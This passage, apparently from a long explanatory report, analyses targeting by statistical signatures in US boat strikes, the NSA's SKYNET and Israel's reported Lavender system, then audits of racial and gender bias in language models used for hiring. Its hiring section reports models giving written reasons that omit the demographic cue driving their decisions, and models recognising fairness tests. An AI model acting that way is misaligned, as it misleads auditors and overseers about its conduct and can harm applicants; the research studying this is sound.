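The meaning of "affiliated" matters even more. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh 2026), a report for WOLA, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes, quotes Representative Sara Jacobs as saying that officials told Congress affiliates could be up to three "hops" from a listed group. It also cites people at a classified briefing who got the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might be enough. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first attack, told lawmakers that one of the 11 dead was a member of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and the other ten were affiliates. By his account, the strike's precision was 9% if the target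 property is membership, but 100% if it includes affiliation, so loosening the definition raises the apparent accuracy even though the intelligence is no better.

### What Congress heard and how the Pentagon replied

At a briefing in late October 2025, Pentagon officials used the phrase "target signature" and described the dead as "enemy KIA" (killed in action). *‘Enemy KIA’*, a CNN report published the following month by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, says military officials admitted to lawmakers, in that briefing and others, that they didn't know the boats' exact destinations or the names of those killed, and lacked the documentation to prosecute them. Four former officials told the Post that the targeting requirements resembled those for signature strikes.

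According to torre.news' *Trump’s ‘drug boat’ attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic*, Jacobs said administration officials had told lawmakers that the boat attacks weren't signature strikes because they relied on more than pattern of life, although the officials did not know the identity of everyone on board. By the definition Heller used, an attack on unidentified people who fit a set of criteria is a signature strike whether the criteria come from video, intercepted calls or both. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told CNN that the government might have more direct information that it was withholding to protect its sources.

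The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the Post's reporting inaccurate and said the department was protecting the country from any threat. Hegseth has said a rigorous process ties every boat to a designated group (*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, The Intercept, 2025). A year into the campaign, a spokesman for Southern Command, which is responsible for the region, told Turse that every target meets the Justice Department's legal criteria (*The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, 2026).

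Those criteria remain secret, and officials have described them inconsistently. In December 2025 the Post's sources said officials assessed affiliation partly by whether drugs were on board. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine said the military used three criteria, which he could not reveal, and that evidence of drugs was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul added that weapons weren't one either. Yet the Justice Department's classified legal opinion reportedly argues that the drugs are lawful military targets because they fund groups with which the United States is at war. If Kaine's account and the reports about the opinion are both right, the government justifies the attacks by the drugs on board without requiring evidence that there are any.

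On September 30, 2026, a federal judge found strong evidence that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its effective law on the strikes. He ordered the government to show him the opinion so he could decide whether to release it, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, one of the organisations that sued for it.

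Neither the Post's investigation nor CNN's report mentions using AI to choose the boats. Armies elsewhere have used machine-generated target lists, but that is not evidence that this campaign uses them.

Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that the attack of November 30, 2026 was the 73rd the government had disclosed. It cites the Associated Press's count of at least 246 dead by then and UPI's count of at least 249. After another attack killed two people in early December, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total at 248 or more.

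### Who was on the boats

Southern Command calls the people it kills "narco-terrorists" but has not published evidence about individual boats. This has much the same effect as the 2012 counting rule, and missiles make it worse because they usually destroy the cargo that could have confirmed or refuted the suspicion. Colombia's then president, Gustavo Petro, complained that his country's prosecutors couldn't investigate without that evidence. Rescuers had recovered three survivors by mid-July 2026, and their home countries have charged none of them, according to Isacson and Walsh.

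Reporters have identified some of the dead by talking to their families and neighbours. The Associated Press learned about nine men from the area around Güiria, a poor coastal town in Venezuela. Most were making their first or second smuggling trip, for at least $500. They included a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two low-level career criminals and a local crime boss. Relatives of two men from Trinidad, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, are suing the US government. They say the men had been working in Venezuela and were on their way home. These cases suggest that the attacks have killed both smugglers, most of them minor, and people who may have had nothing to do with drugs. However, the cases aren't a random sample, and relatives have reasons to deny that someone was smuggling.

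The Coast Guard's searches of suspicious boats are a better guide to the accuracy of the intelligence. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the boats it stopped on suspicion of smuggling had no contraband. If the military's intelligence is equally good, about 15 of the 73 attacks hit boats without drugs. The number could be lower if the military waits for stronger evidence or if some crews threw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. It could be higher if the military really doesn't require evidence of drugs.

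### What would make a strike rational

The threshold formula for Ruth's bank also applies to missile strikes, where a false positive kills an innocent person. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a militant go, a strike has the lower expected harm only when the target is more than 90% likely to be a militant.

That requirement is hard to meet where militants are rare. In a hypothetical district, 200 of the 10,000 men of military age are militants. If 90% of the militants and 10% of the other men sometimes travel armed in a truck, that pattern fits 180 militants and 980 others, so its precision is only 16%. To reach 90%, a pattern that fits 180 militants could fit no more than 20 of the other 9,800 men. Planning an attack might be distinctive enough to meet that standard, but being a young man near other suspects is not. An army that records its mistakes as successes can't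 find out which of its signatures meet it.

Whether to attack a boat also depends on the alternative. If the intelligence is right 80% of the time and the only other option is to let the boat through, attacking does less expected harm as long as killing an innocent crew is less than four times as bad as letting a shipment through. But the Coast Guard can often stop the boat. If it would catch nine out of ten, attacking stops only a tenth as many extra shipments, and does less expected harm only if killing an innocent crew is less than 0.4 times as bad as letting a shipment through. Both thresholds would be lower if the deaths of guilty smugglers also counted as harm.

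The sum leaves out any deterrence of other smugglers, which the administration could cite as a benefit, but Isacson and Walsh found little sign that the attacks had affected the supply of drugs. Deterrence also requires that people can protect themselves by not smuggling. Residents of parts of coastal Colombia and Ecuador told the New York Times that whole communities had stopped fishing, because fishermen and traffickers use the same kind of small boat. President Trump said in September 2025 that he wouldn't want to go fishing if he were a fisherman. If honest fishermen also fear the missiles, the attacks discourage going to sea as well as smuggling.

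### Whether accuracy would make it permissible

Even if the intelligence were perfect and everyone on every boat was smuggling drugs for a listed group, that generally wouldn't justify killing them outside an armed conflict. Human rights law generally allows a state to kill someone only when that is necessary to stop an imminent threat to life, and being a smuggler isn't such a threat. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Post that reasonable certainty would be a perfectly reasonable standard if the United States were actually at war, but that killing people on that basis outside an armed conflict would be a gross violation of human rights. Heller similarly concluded that most of the signature strikes in the earlier campaigns that the law of war permits would be unlawful under human rights law.

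The administration says it is at war because the listed groups use drugs to kill Americans. Many legal experts reject this, and Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* argues that the crews, the drugs and the boats are all unlawful targets. Anyone who accepts that there is a war still has to explain why a fisherman earning $500 for a trip is a fighter in it, since civilians don't normally become combatants by helping an armed group make money. Not every shipment threatens Americans, either, as officials have said the cocaine on the first boat was headed to Suriname.

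The law of war lets soldiers kill on evidence too weak to convict anyone. A court that convicts one of the 100 prisoners in the yard would be punishing him for something he may not have done, whereas a soldier who fires at an armed militant is trying to prevent an attack. This makes it easier to defend a strike on unnamed men preparing a bomb, if the signature is accurate and nobody could have captured them. It doesn't help justify killing an unarmed courier whom the Coast Guard could have arrested, even if the military correctly identified him as one.

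## SKYNET and Lavender: machine scores for suspected militants

The officials who ran signature strikes compared a few suspects at a time with what they expected of militants. With enough phone records, a computer can make a similar comparison for everyone in a country and give each person a score. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in Pakistan with a program called SKYNET. Israeli intelligence officers say the army used another system, Lavender, to choose whom to bomb in Gaza.

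### Looking for couriers

Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier because spies could monitor their phones. In 2012, NSA analysts tried to identify the couriers from how they used their own phones. The analysts described the experiment in a set of slides, *SKYNET* (2015), which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published.

The analysts had records of about 55 million phone identities in Pakistan. They calculated 80 features for each, such as how many cell towers the phone had connected to. According to The Intercept (2015), a second NSA presentation listed other behaviour that interested the agency, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and receiving calls but never making any.

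Seven of the phone identities belonged to known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts drew another 100,000 at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their results into a score. To test it, they trained it to tell six of the couriers from ordinary phone users, then checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each courier had been left out once.

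A threshold low enough to catch half the couriers also caught 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then found more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or 8 phones in 100,000.

### Small error rates in a large population

The false alarm rate is the share of non-couriers whom the program flags. The program's precision also depends on how many couriers there are. Suppose there were 1,000 in Pakistan.

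| | At a 0.18% false alarm rate | At a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers flagged (half of 1,000) | 500 | 500 |
| Other people flagged, out of 55 million | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 10% |

Even with the better program, nine out of ten flagged people would not be couriers. If there were only 100 couriers, about 99% of flagged people would not be couriers.

Early press reports got some of these numbers wrong. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) correctly gave 99,000 for the higher rate but wrongly gave 15,000 for the lower one, because Grothoff and Porup applied 0.008% to Pakistan's whole population instead of the 55 million phones. SiliconANGLE (2016) attached the 99,000 to the lower rate.

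George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the program would make fewer mistakes if the NSA applied it only to people close to known suspects. If it scored 10,000 such people, 500 of them couriers, then at the 0.18% false-positive rate it would flag 250 couriers and 17 others, so 94% of the people flagged would be couriers. But a militant's friends and relatives probably travel and make calls more like a courier than a random Pakistani does. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of the non-couriers in this group, only 34% of the people flagged would be couriers. In the experiment, the analysts scored all 55 million people and deliberately did not start from the contacts of known suspects.

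### What seven examples can't establish

Both false alarm rates are imprecise because they depend on the scores of only seven couriers. To catch half of them, the analysts had to set the threshold near the middle courier's score. With a different seven, that score could have been much higher or lower, which would have changed the false alarm rate. If the program caught four of the seven, it could plausibly catch anywhere from 18% to 90% of all similar couriers.

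The NSA's own results suggest this instability. The extra training examples cut the false alarm rate by more than 95%, but worsened the average reciprocal of the couriers' ranks from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This second measure depends mostly on the couriers near the top of the list. With only seven couriers, a change in the rank of one or two can produce either result.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had tested the program on the same records it used for training. The analysts avoided this problem for the couriers by leaving each one out of the training data when testing on it. The slides don't show whether they trained and tested the program on the same phones from the random sample of 100,000. If they did, they had already trained it to treat those phones as innocent, and it would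 probably raise more false alarms among the rest of the 55 million.

Grothoff and Porup also point out that the seven couriers came from one known group. A courier left out of the training data may have resembled the other six because they shared contacts and routes. In that case the test measured how well the program could find a missing member of this group, and the program would overlook couriers who worked differently. Ball, more mildly, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

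The NSA had one piece of evidence that did not depend on the seven couriers. When the analysts scored all 55 million phones, 21 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one in 500 phones chosen at random. The program was therefore finding phones that interested the agency. But the agency may have chosen its surveillance targets partly for their travel and contacts, so the program could have been reproducing the agency's existing suspicions, including mistaken ones. According to The Intercept, the high scorers also included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone the analysts described only as "Sikh Extremist".

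### A reporter who travelled like a courier

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts presented this result as a success and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. He denies being a member.

Zaidan's job required him to behave much like a courier. He travelled to meet militants, interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, and received tapes of bin Laden's messages for broadcast. His phone records were good evidence that he was in touch with al-Qaeda, but they would have looked much the same whether he was a member or a reporter. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating a reporter's normal work as evidence of terrorism.

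Whether Zaidan's high score was an error depends on whom the NSA wanted to find. If it wanted people whose movements might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders, he was a useful result, whether or not it should spy on journalists. He was a false positive, by his own account, if it wanted members of al-Qaeda. The program may not have caused that mistake, since he already had a number in a US terrorism database.

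Nothing in the slides shows that a SKYNET score triggered a strike, despite the title of Grothoff and Porup's article. The analysts called their results preliminary. A courier can also be more useful to follow than to kill, as the CIA found when one led it to bin Laden. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, did say in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he could have meant other uses of phone records.

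Zaidan sued the US government, believing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims in 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge accepted for the purposes of the case that his name was on a SKYNET list, but found that only speculation connected that list to a kill list. Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. Both lists were secret, so he had little chance of proving a connection, and the ruling doesn't show that there was none.

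### How Lavender reportedly scored people

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation published with its sister outlet Local Call, makes much stronger claims about strikes. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

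Human Rights Watch (2024) linked Lavender to a tool that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described in a lecture in 2023. That tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some known militants and many people whose status nobody has established. A model trained to separate the two groups estimates how likely someone is to be on the army's list of known militants. If the army knows a share c of all militants, then for people with characteristics x,

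Pr(on the list | x) = c × Pr(militant | x),

but only if c is the same for every kind of militant. Suppose the army knows half of the commanders but only 5% of the foot soldiers. If 20% of the people who behave like commanders are militants, 10% of them will be on the list. If 40% of the people who behave like foot soldiers are militants, only 2% will be. The model will score the first group higher, although its members are half as likely to be militants. This could have been a serious problem for Lavender, because a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and most of the people it marked were supposedly junior.

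The training examples may also have changed what the system detected. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on these examples would give high scores to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. If the other 10% were errors, and the same rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is roughly 0.16% of Gaza's residents, close to SKYNET's first false alarm rate of 0.18%. But Lavender's precision would be 90%, compared with about 0.5% for SKYNET,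 because militants made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's.

A random sample of several hundred is much better evidence than seven couriers. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. One source asked whether someone who helped Hamas without pay, or who had left it, should count as an operative.

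### The army's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

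The statement about directives could be true even if officers ignored them. The denial of prediction is harder to accept, because in the 2023 lecture the head of AI described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch thinks the system described was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the lecture can't show how officers used Lavender after October 7.

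The officers' accounts are also not entirely consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, but general approval to use Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, said that Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully check the claims without access to its systems.

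### Behaviour, association and sex

Almost all the features the NSA described were things people do, such as travelling or swapping SIM cards. Lavender reportedly combined behaviour with associations, and officers then checked the person's sex, a demographic trait. Behaviour is usually the better signature, but Zaidan's case shows that people can have innocent reasons for behaving like a suspect. Some of the people Lavender reportedly marked by mistake had done nothing suspicious but were related to a militant, had the same name and nickname as one, or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

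War can also make a useful clue much less useful. In a 2021 book about a similar "target machine", the commander of Unit 8200 listed frequent changes of phone and address among the features that could raise someone's score. If 40% of militants and 5% of other people moved often before the war, moving often would be eight times as common among militants. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. If 90% of militants and 80% of others were then moving, moving would barely distinguish the two groups. Human Rights Watch notes that people in war zones often change phones too. The army has not said whether Lavender used either feature or whether anyone adjusted the system for the war.

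### Twenty seconds to check for a man

Before approving a strike on a junior militant, an officer reportedly only had to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man, usually by listening to the person's voice. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said this check took about 20 seconds. Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake.

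The check could catch only mistakes about women. Let p be the list's precision and m the share of the wrongly marked people who are male. If all the militants are men, the precision after removing the women is

p / (p + (1 − p)m).

Suppose Lavender marks 900 militants and 100 other people, and 90 of those 100 are men. Checking that each target is male removes the ten women and leaves 90 civilian men among 990 targets, so the share of targets who are militants rises only from 90% to 90.9%. If half of the wrongly marked people were women, it would rise to 94.7%.

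Checking that a target was male probably removed far fewer than half of the errors, because most of the people wrongly flagged were probably men. Lavender had learned from militants who were men, so any feature more common among men could raise a person's score, much as a supermarket could stand in for race in a lending model. B. said that most of its mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check would catch the error if he had given it to his wife, but it gave a civilian man no protection because it confirmed only that the target was male.

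Two sources defended relying on the scores. One said that officers had no time in a war to investigate every junior militant. The other, B., trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A program may well judge whom to kill more consistently than angry or grieving soldiers, but that does not justify failing to check whose phone it is. In earlier wars, the army had reportedly cross-checked the evidence against each person before approving such a strike, although it was then looking for only a few dozen senior commanders.

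### Lowering the threshold to find more targets

B. also said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people had high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The invented numbers below illustrate the possible effects of lowering the threshold.

| Score | Militants | Other people | Precision in this band | Precision of the list down to this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
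| 90 to 100 | 9,000 | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| 80 to 89 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 86% |
| 70 to 79 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 69% |

If the army lowers the threshold from 90 to 70, its list grows from 9,500 people to 27,500. Only 40% of the people in the lowest score band are militants, although the list as a whole is still 69% accurate. An officer deciding whether to attack someone with a score of 72 should use the 40% figure, because it is the precision for people with similar scores. An accuracy check made at the old threshold doesn't apply to the people the army adds later.

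If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a militant go, a target must be at least 90% likely to be a militant, and only people in the top band meet that requirement. A mistake is just as bad when no one in that band is left. But when commanders demand a fixed number of targets a day, the required probability falls to whatever produces that number, and it keeps falling if the army attacks the highest scorers first.

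A lower threshold also changes the kinds of people the system flags. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers, who helped Hamas's government but posed little danger to soldiers. Counting police officers as operatives also makes the list look more precise, just as calling ten men on a boat "affiliates" made an American strike look more precise.

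### Civilian deaths that better scores would not prevent

Even a perfectly accurate list would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths the sources described. They said the army usually bombed junior militants at home, at night, and at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and Lavender is right about 90 of the men. The bombs kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect list, the army would not bomb the ten wrong houses, and the 110 people in them would live. The other 900 civilians would still die, because they live with men Lavender correctly identified.

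The IDF said it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. If the sources are right about the fixed limits, the army decided in advance how many civilians it would accept killing, and improving the scores would not have changed that decision.

A more recent case shows how a focus on AI can draw attention away from such decisions. On February 28, 2026, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to 12. Much of the early coverage was about whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude was responsible. Baker (2026) argues in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, and blames choices that people had made over many years.

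## Language models and hiring software that read names, dialects and careers

An employer that screens job applications with a language model doesn't have to choose features the way the NSA's analysts chose 80 to describe each phone identity in Pakistan. The model reads the whole application as text, so it can respond to anything that hints at an applicant's race, sex or age, even if the employer never asked about them.

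### What an application gives away

If 13% of applicants are Black, and a certain first name is 20 times as common among Black applicants as among everyone else, then by Bayes' rule an applicant with that name is about 75% likely to be Black. Morehouse College is a historically Black college for men, so a degree from it indicates both race and sex. Someone who finished college in 1994 is probably in their fifties. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites research finding that language models can also infer demographic traits from writing style. Deleting the name from a résumé therefore leaves plenty of other information that indicates the same traits.

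Models learn these connections because doing so helps them predict text. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next word in a huge collection of documents. Its loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word, and training minimizes the average loss. A model that links the name Emily with women will better predict whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she".

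The same process can teach a language model stereotypes. Suppose that writers in the training documents call the speaker lazy three times in 1,000 after a sentence in a certain dialect, but only once in 1,000 after the same sentence in standard English. The model then gets the lowest average loss by giving that description a probability of 0.3% after the dialect and 0.1% after standard English. Training doesn't check whether speakers of the dialect are lazy. A bank's records eventually show who repaid, but a language model at this stage learns only from what people wrote.

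Developers then usually train the model on ratings of its answers by people or other models. A rater will mark down an openly racist answer, but a rater who sees the model give a résumé a score of 70 can't tell that it would have scored 75 under another name. This preference training may therefore remove openly racist answers but leave the unequal scores. It might also overcorrect if raters prefer answers that are generous to disadvantaged groups, because the model could learn to raise its scores whenever it detects a sign that someone belongs to one.

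### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, published in *Nature* later that year), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for stereotypes that language models don't express openly. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They then asked 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4, what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and compared the probabilities the models gave to various adjectives. Race never appeared in the question, and only the dialect changed within each pair.

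GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the researchers asked about them directly, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when they showed it the dialect instead. Across the models, the adjectives linked to the dialect most resembled the stereotypes that white American students had reported in 1933. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English could explain the results, and found that neither adequately did.

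Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and were least likely to match them with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life or death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so these figures measure an association, not what a working system would do. The association would still be troubling in a trial, because a defendant's dialect is not evidence of guilt.

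Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what that training had changed. They scored the favourability of each model's top adjectives from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

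Only the first row shows a statistically significant improvement. The two models may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits what we would expect if raters could recognise open racism but not hidden racism. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

### Résumés with a company attached

Earlier studies had found that a short instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps when models judged résumés. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still worked when the task looked more like real hiring. They used real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and tried four anti-bias instructions.

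With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were small. They grew when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The gaps reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

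The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language did not explain their direction.

They also removed the names and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white.

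### Audits of newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names for callbacks 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment had found among large American employers. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

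Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in preference training reversed the direction of the gap. That is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than stages of training, and only one of their models dates from 2023. Model size or some other difference may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

The gaps are smaller in other recent tests. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) told 18 models each applicant's race, sex and age outright. On a scale of 0 to 100, ratings for a management job were 1.14 points higher for Black applicants than for white ones, 0.37 higher for women than for men, and 0.38 lower for old applicants than for young ones. The direction of a gap can change with the task, as when Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants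 higher than white ones for the job but lower for a loan.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied only the names on profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, they found no gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. Being listed first among four candidates moved an applicant up 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. Very small gaps remain possible, and the study used only 12 basic profiles for each task.

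It also showed a weakness in the usual method of presenting identical applications under different names. The models ranked these applications equally, and 89% of the time they described the task in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers described it that way. A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, although the equal rankings don't prove this, since the applications were equally good. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on the applications that differed in quality.

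Other cues produce gaps in the opposite direction. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of the job advertisement they gave to six models that anyone can download. Assertive, achievement-focused language lowered female candidates' scores, and coded language suggesting that outsiders were unwelcome lowered non-white candidates' scores. An employer who tested a model with only one neutral advertisement could miss both effects.

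Racial and gender bias therefore varies between current models, so an employer can't measure it once and correct it. Most of the recent tests with names find small gaps or none, and the gaps usually favour Black applicants and women. None of these 2026 audits repeated the dialect experiment, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to dialect. If preference training mainly changes how models respond to cues that raters recognise, a model could favour applicants with Black-sounding names and still give a lower score to a cover letter in African American English.

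### Reasons that leave out the cue

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading the reasons a model gives. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check. Their program generates a list of traits that might matter, adds them to an application or removes them, and records whether the model mentions the trait when its decision changes. A trait counts as an unmentioned bias if the model mentions it in at most 30% of those cases. In hiring tests of seven models, the unmentioned effects of race and sex were about 3 to 5 percentage points, again in favour of Black applicants and women.

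In a lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants slightly more often if they belonged to a minority religion, but when religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one such case, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other, though the finances were identical. Either explanation would have seemed sensible on its own.

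Models sometimes mention the trait in their reasoning. The program rejected four of its six gender tests for Grok 4.1 Fast because the model's reasoning cited gender too often. But the program also counts a statement that gender is "not a factor" as citing it, so a citation doesn't prove that the model relied on gender. Written reasons can show that a model relied on a trait, but the absence of the trait from them is poor evidence that it didn't.

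### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that recruit with Workday's software and was rejected every time. According to HR Dive, some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a computer had made them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

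According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the case in January 2024 because one man's experience was not enough to show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity. Mobley revised his complaint, and that July the court let it proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent when they hand over part of their hiring to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

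In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over can join if they applied through Workday and didn't get a recommendation. The standard at that stage is lenient, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out, and the court examines the evidence more closely later. The collective could be very large, because employers using Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to court filings described in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

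On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also kept a disability claim explicitly about proxies. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software can treat signs of medical leave or recovery as evidence of illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add it. In July, according to Law360, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

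Workday says that the claims are false, that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that its technology considers only job qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify classes for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the collective. It also says that two different companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. The hearing on the collective is due on March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

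The rulings so far have decided only which claims may proceed. No court has found that Workday's tools rejected anyone because of age, race or disability, or that they rejected protected groups more often. The experiments on language models can't establish either, because a matching tool that compares skills with a job description may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

### Proving that a system with no field for race relies on race

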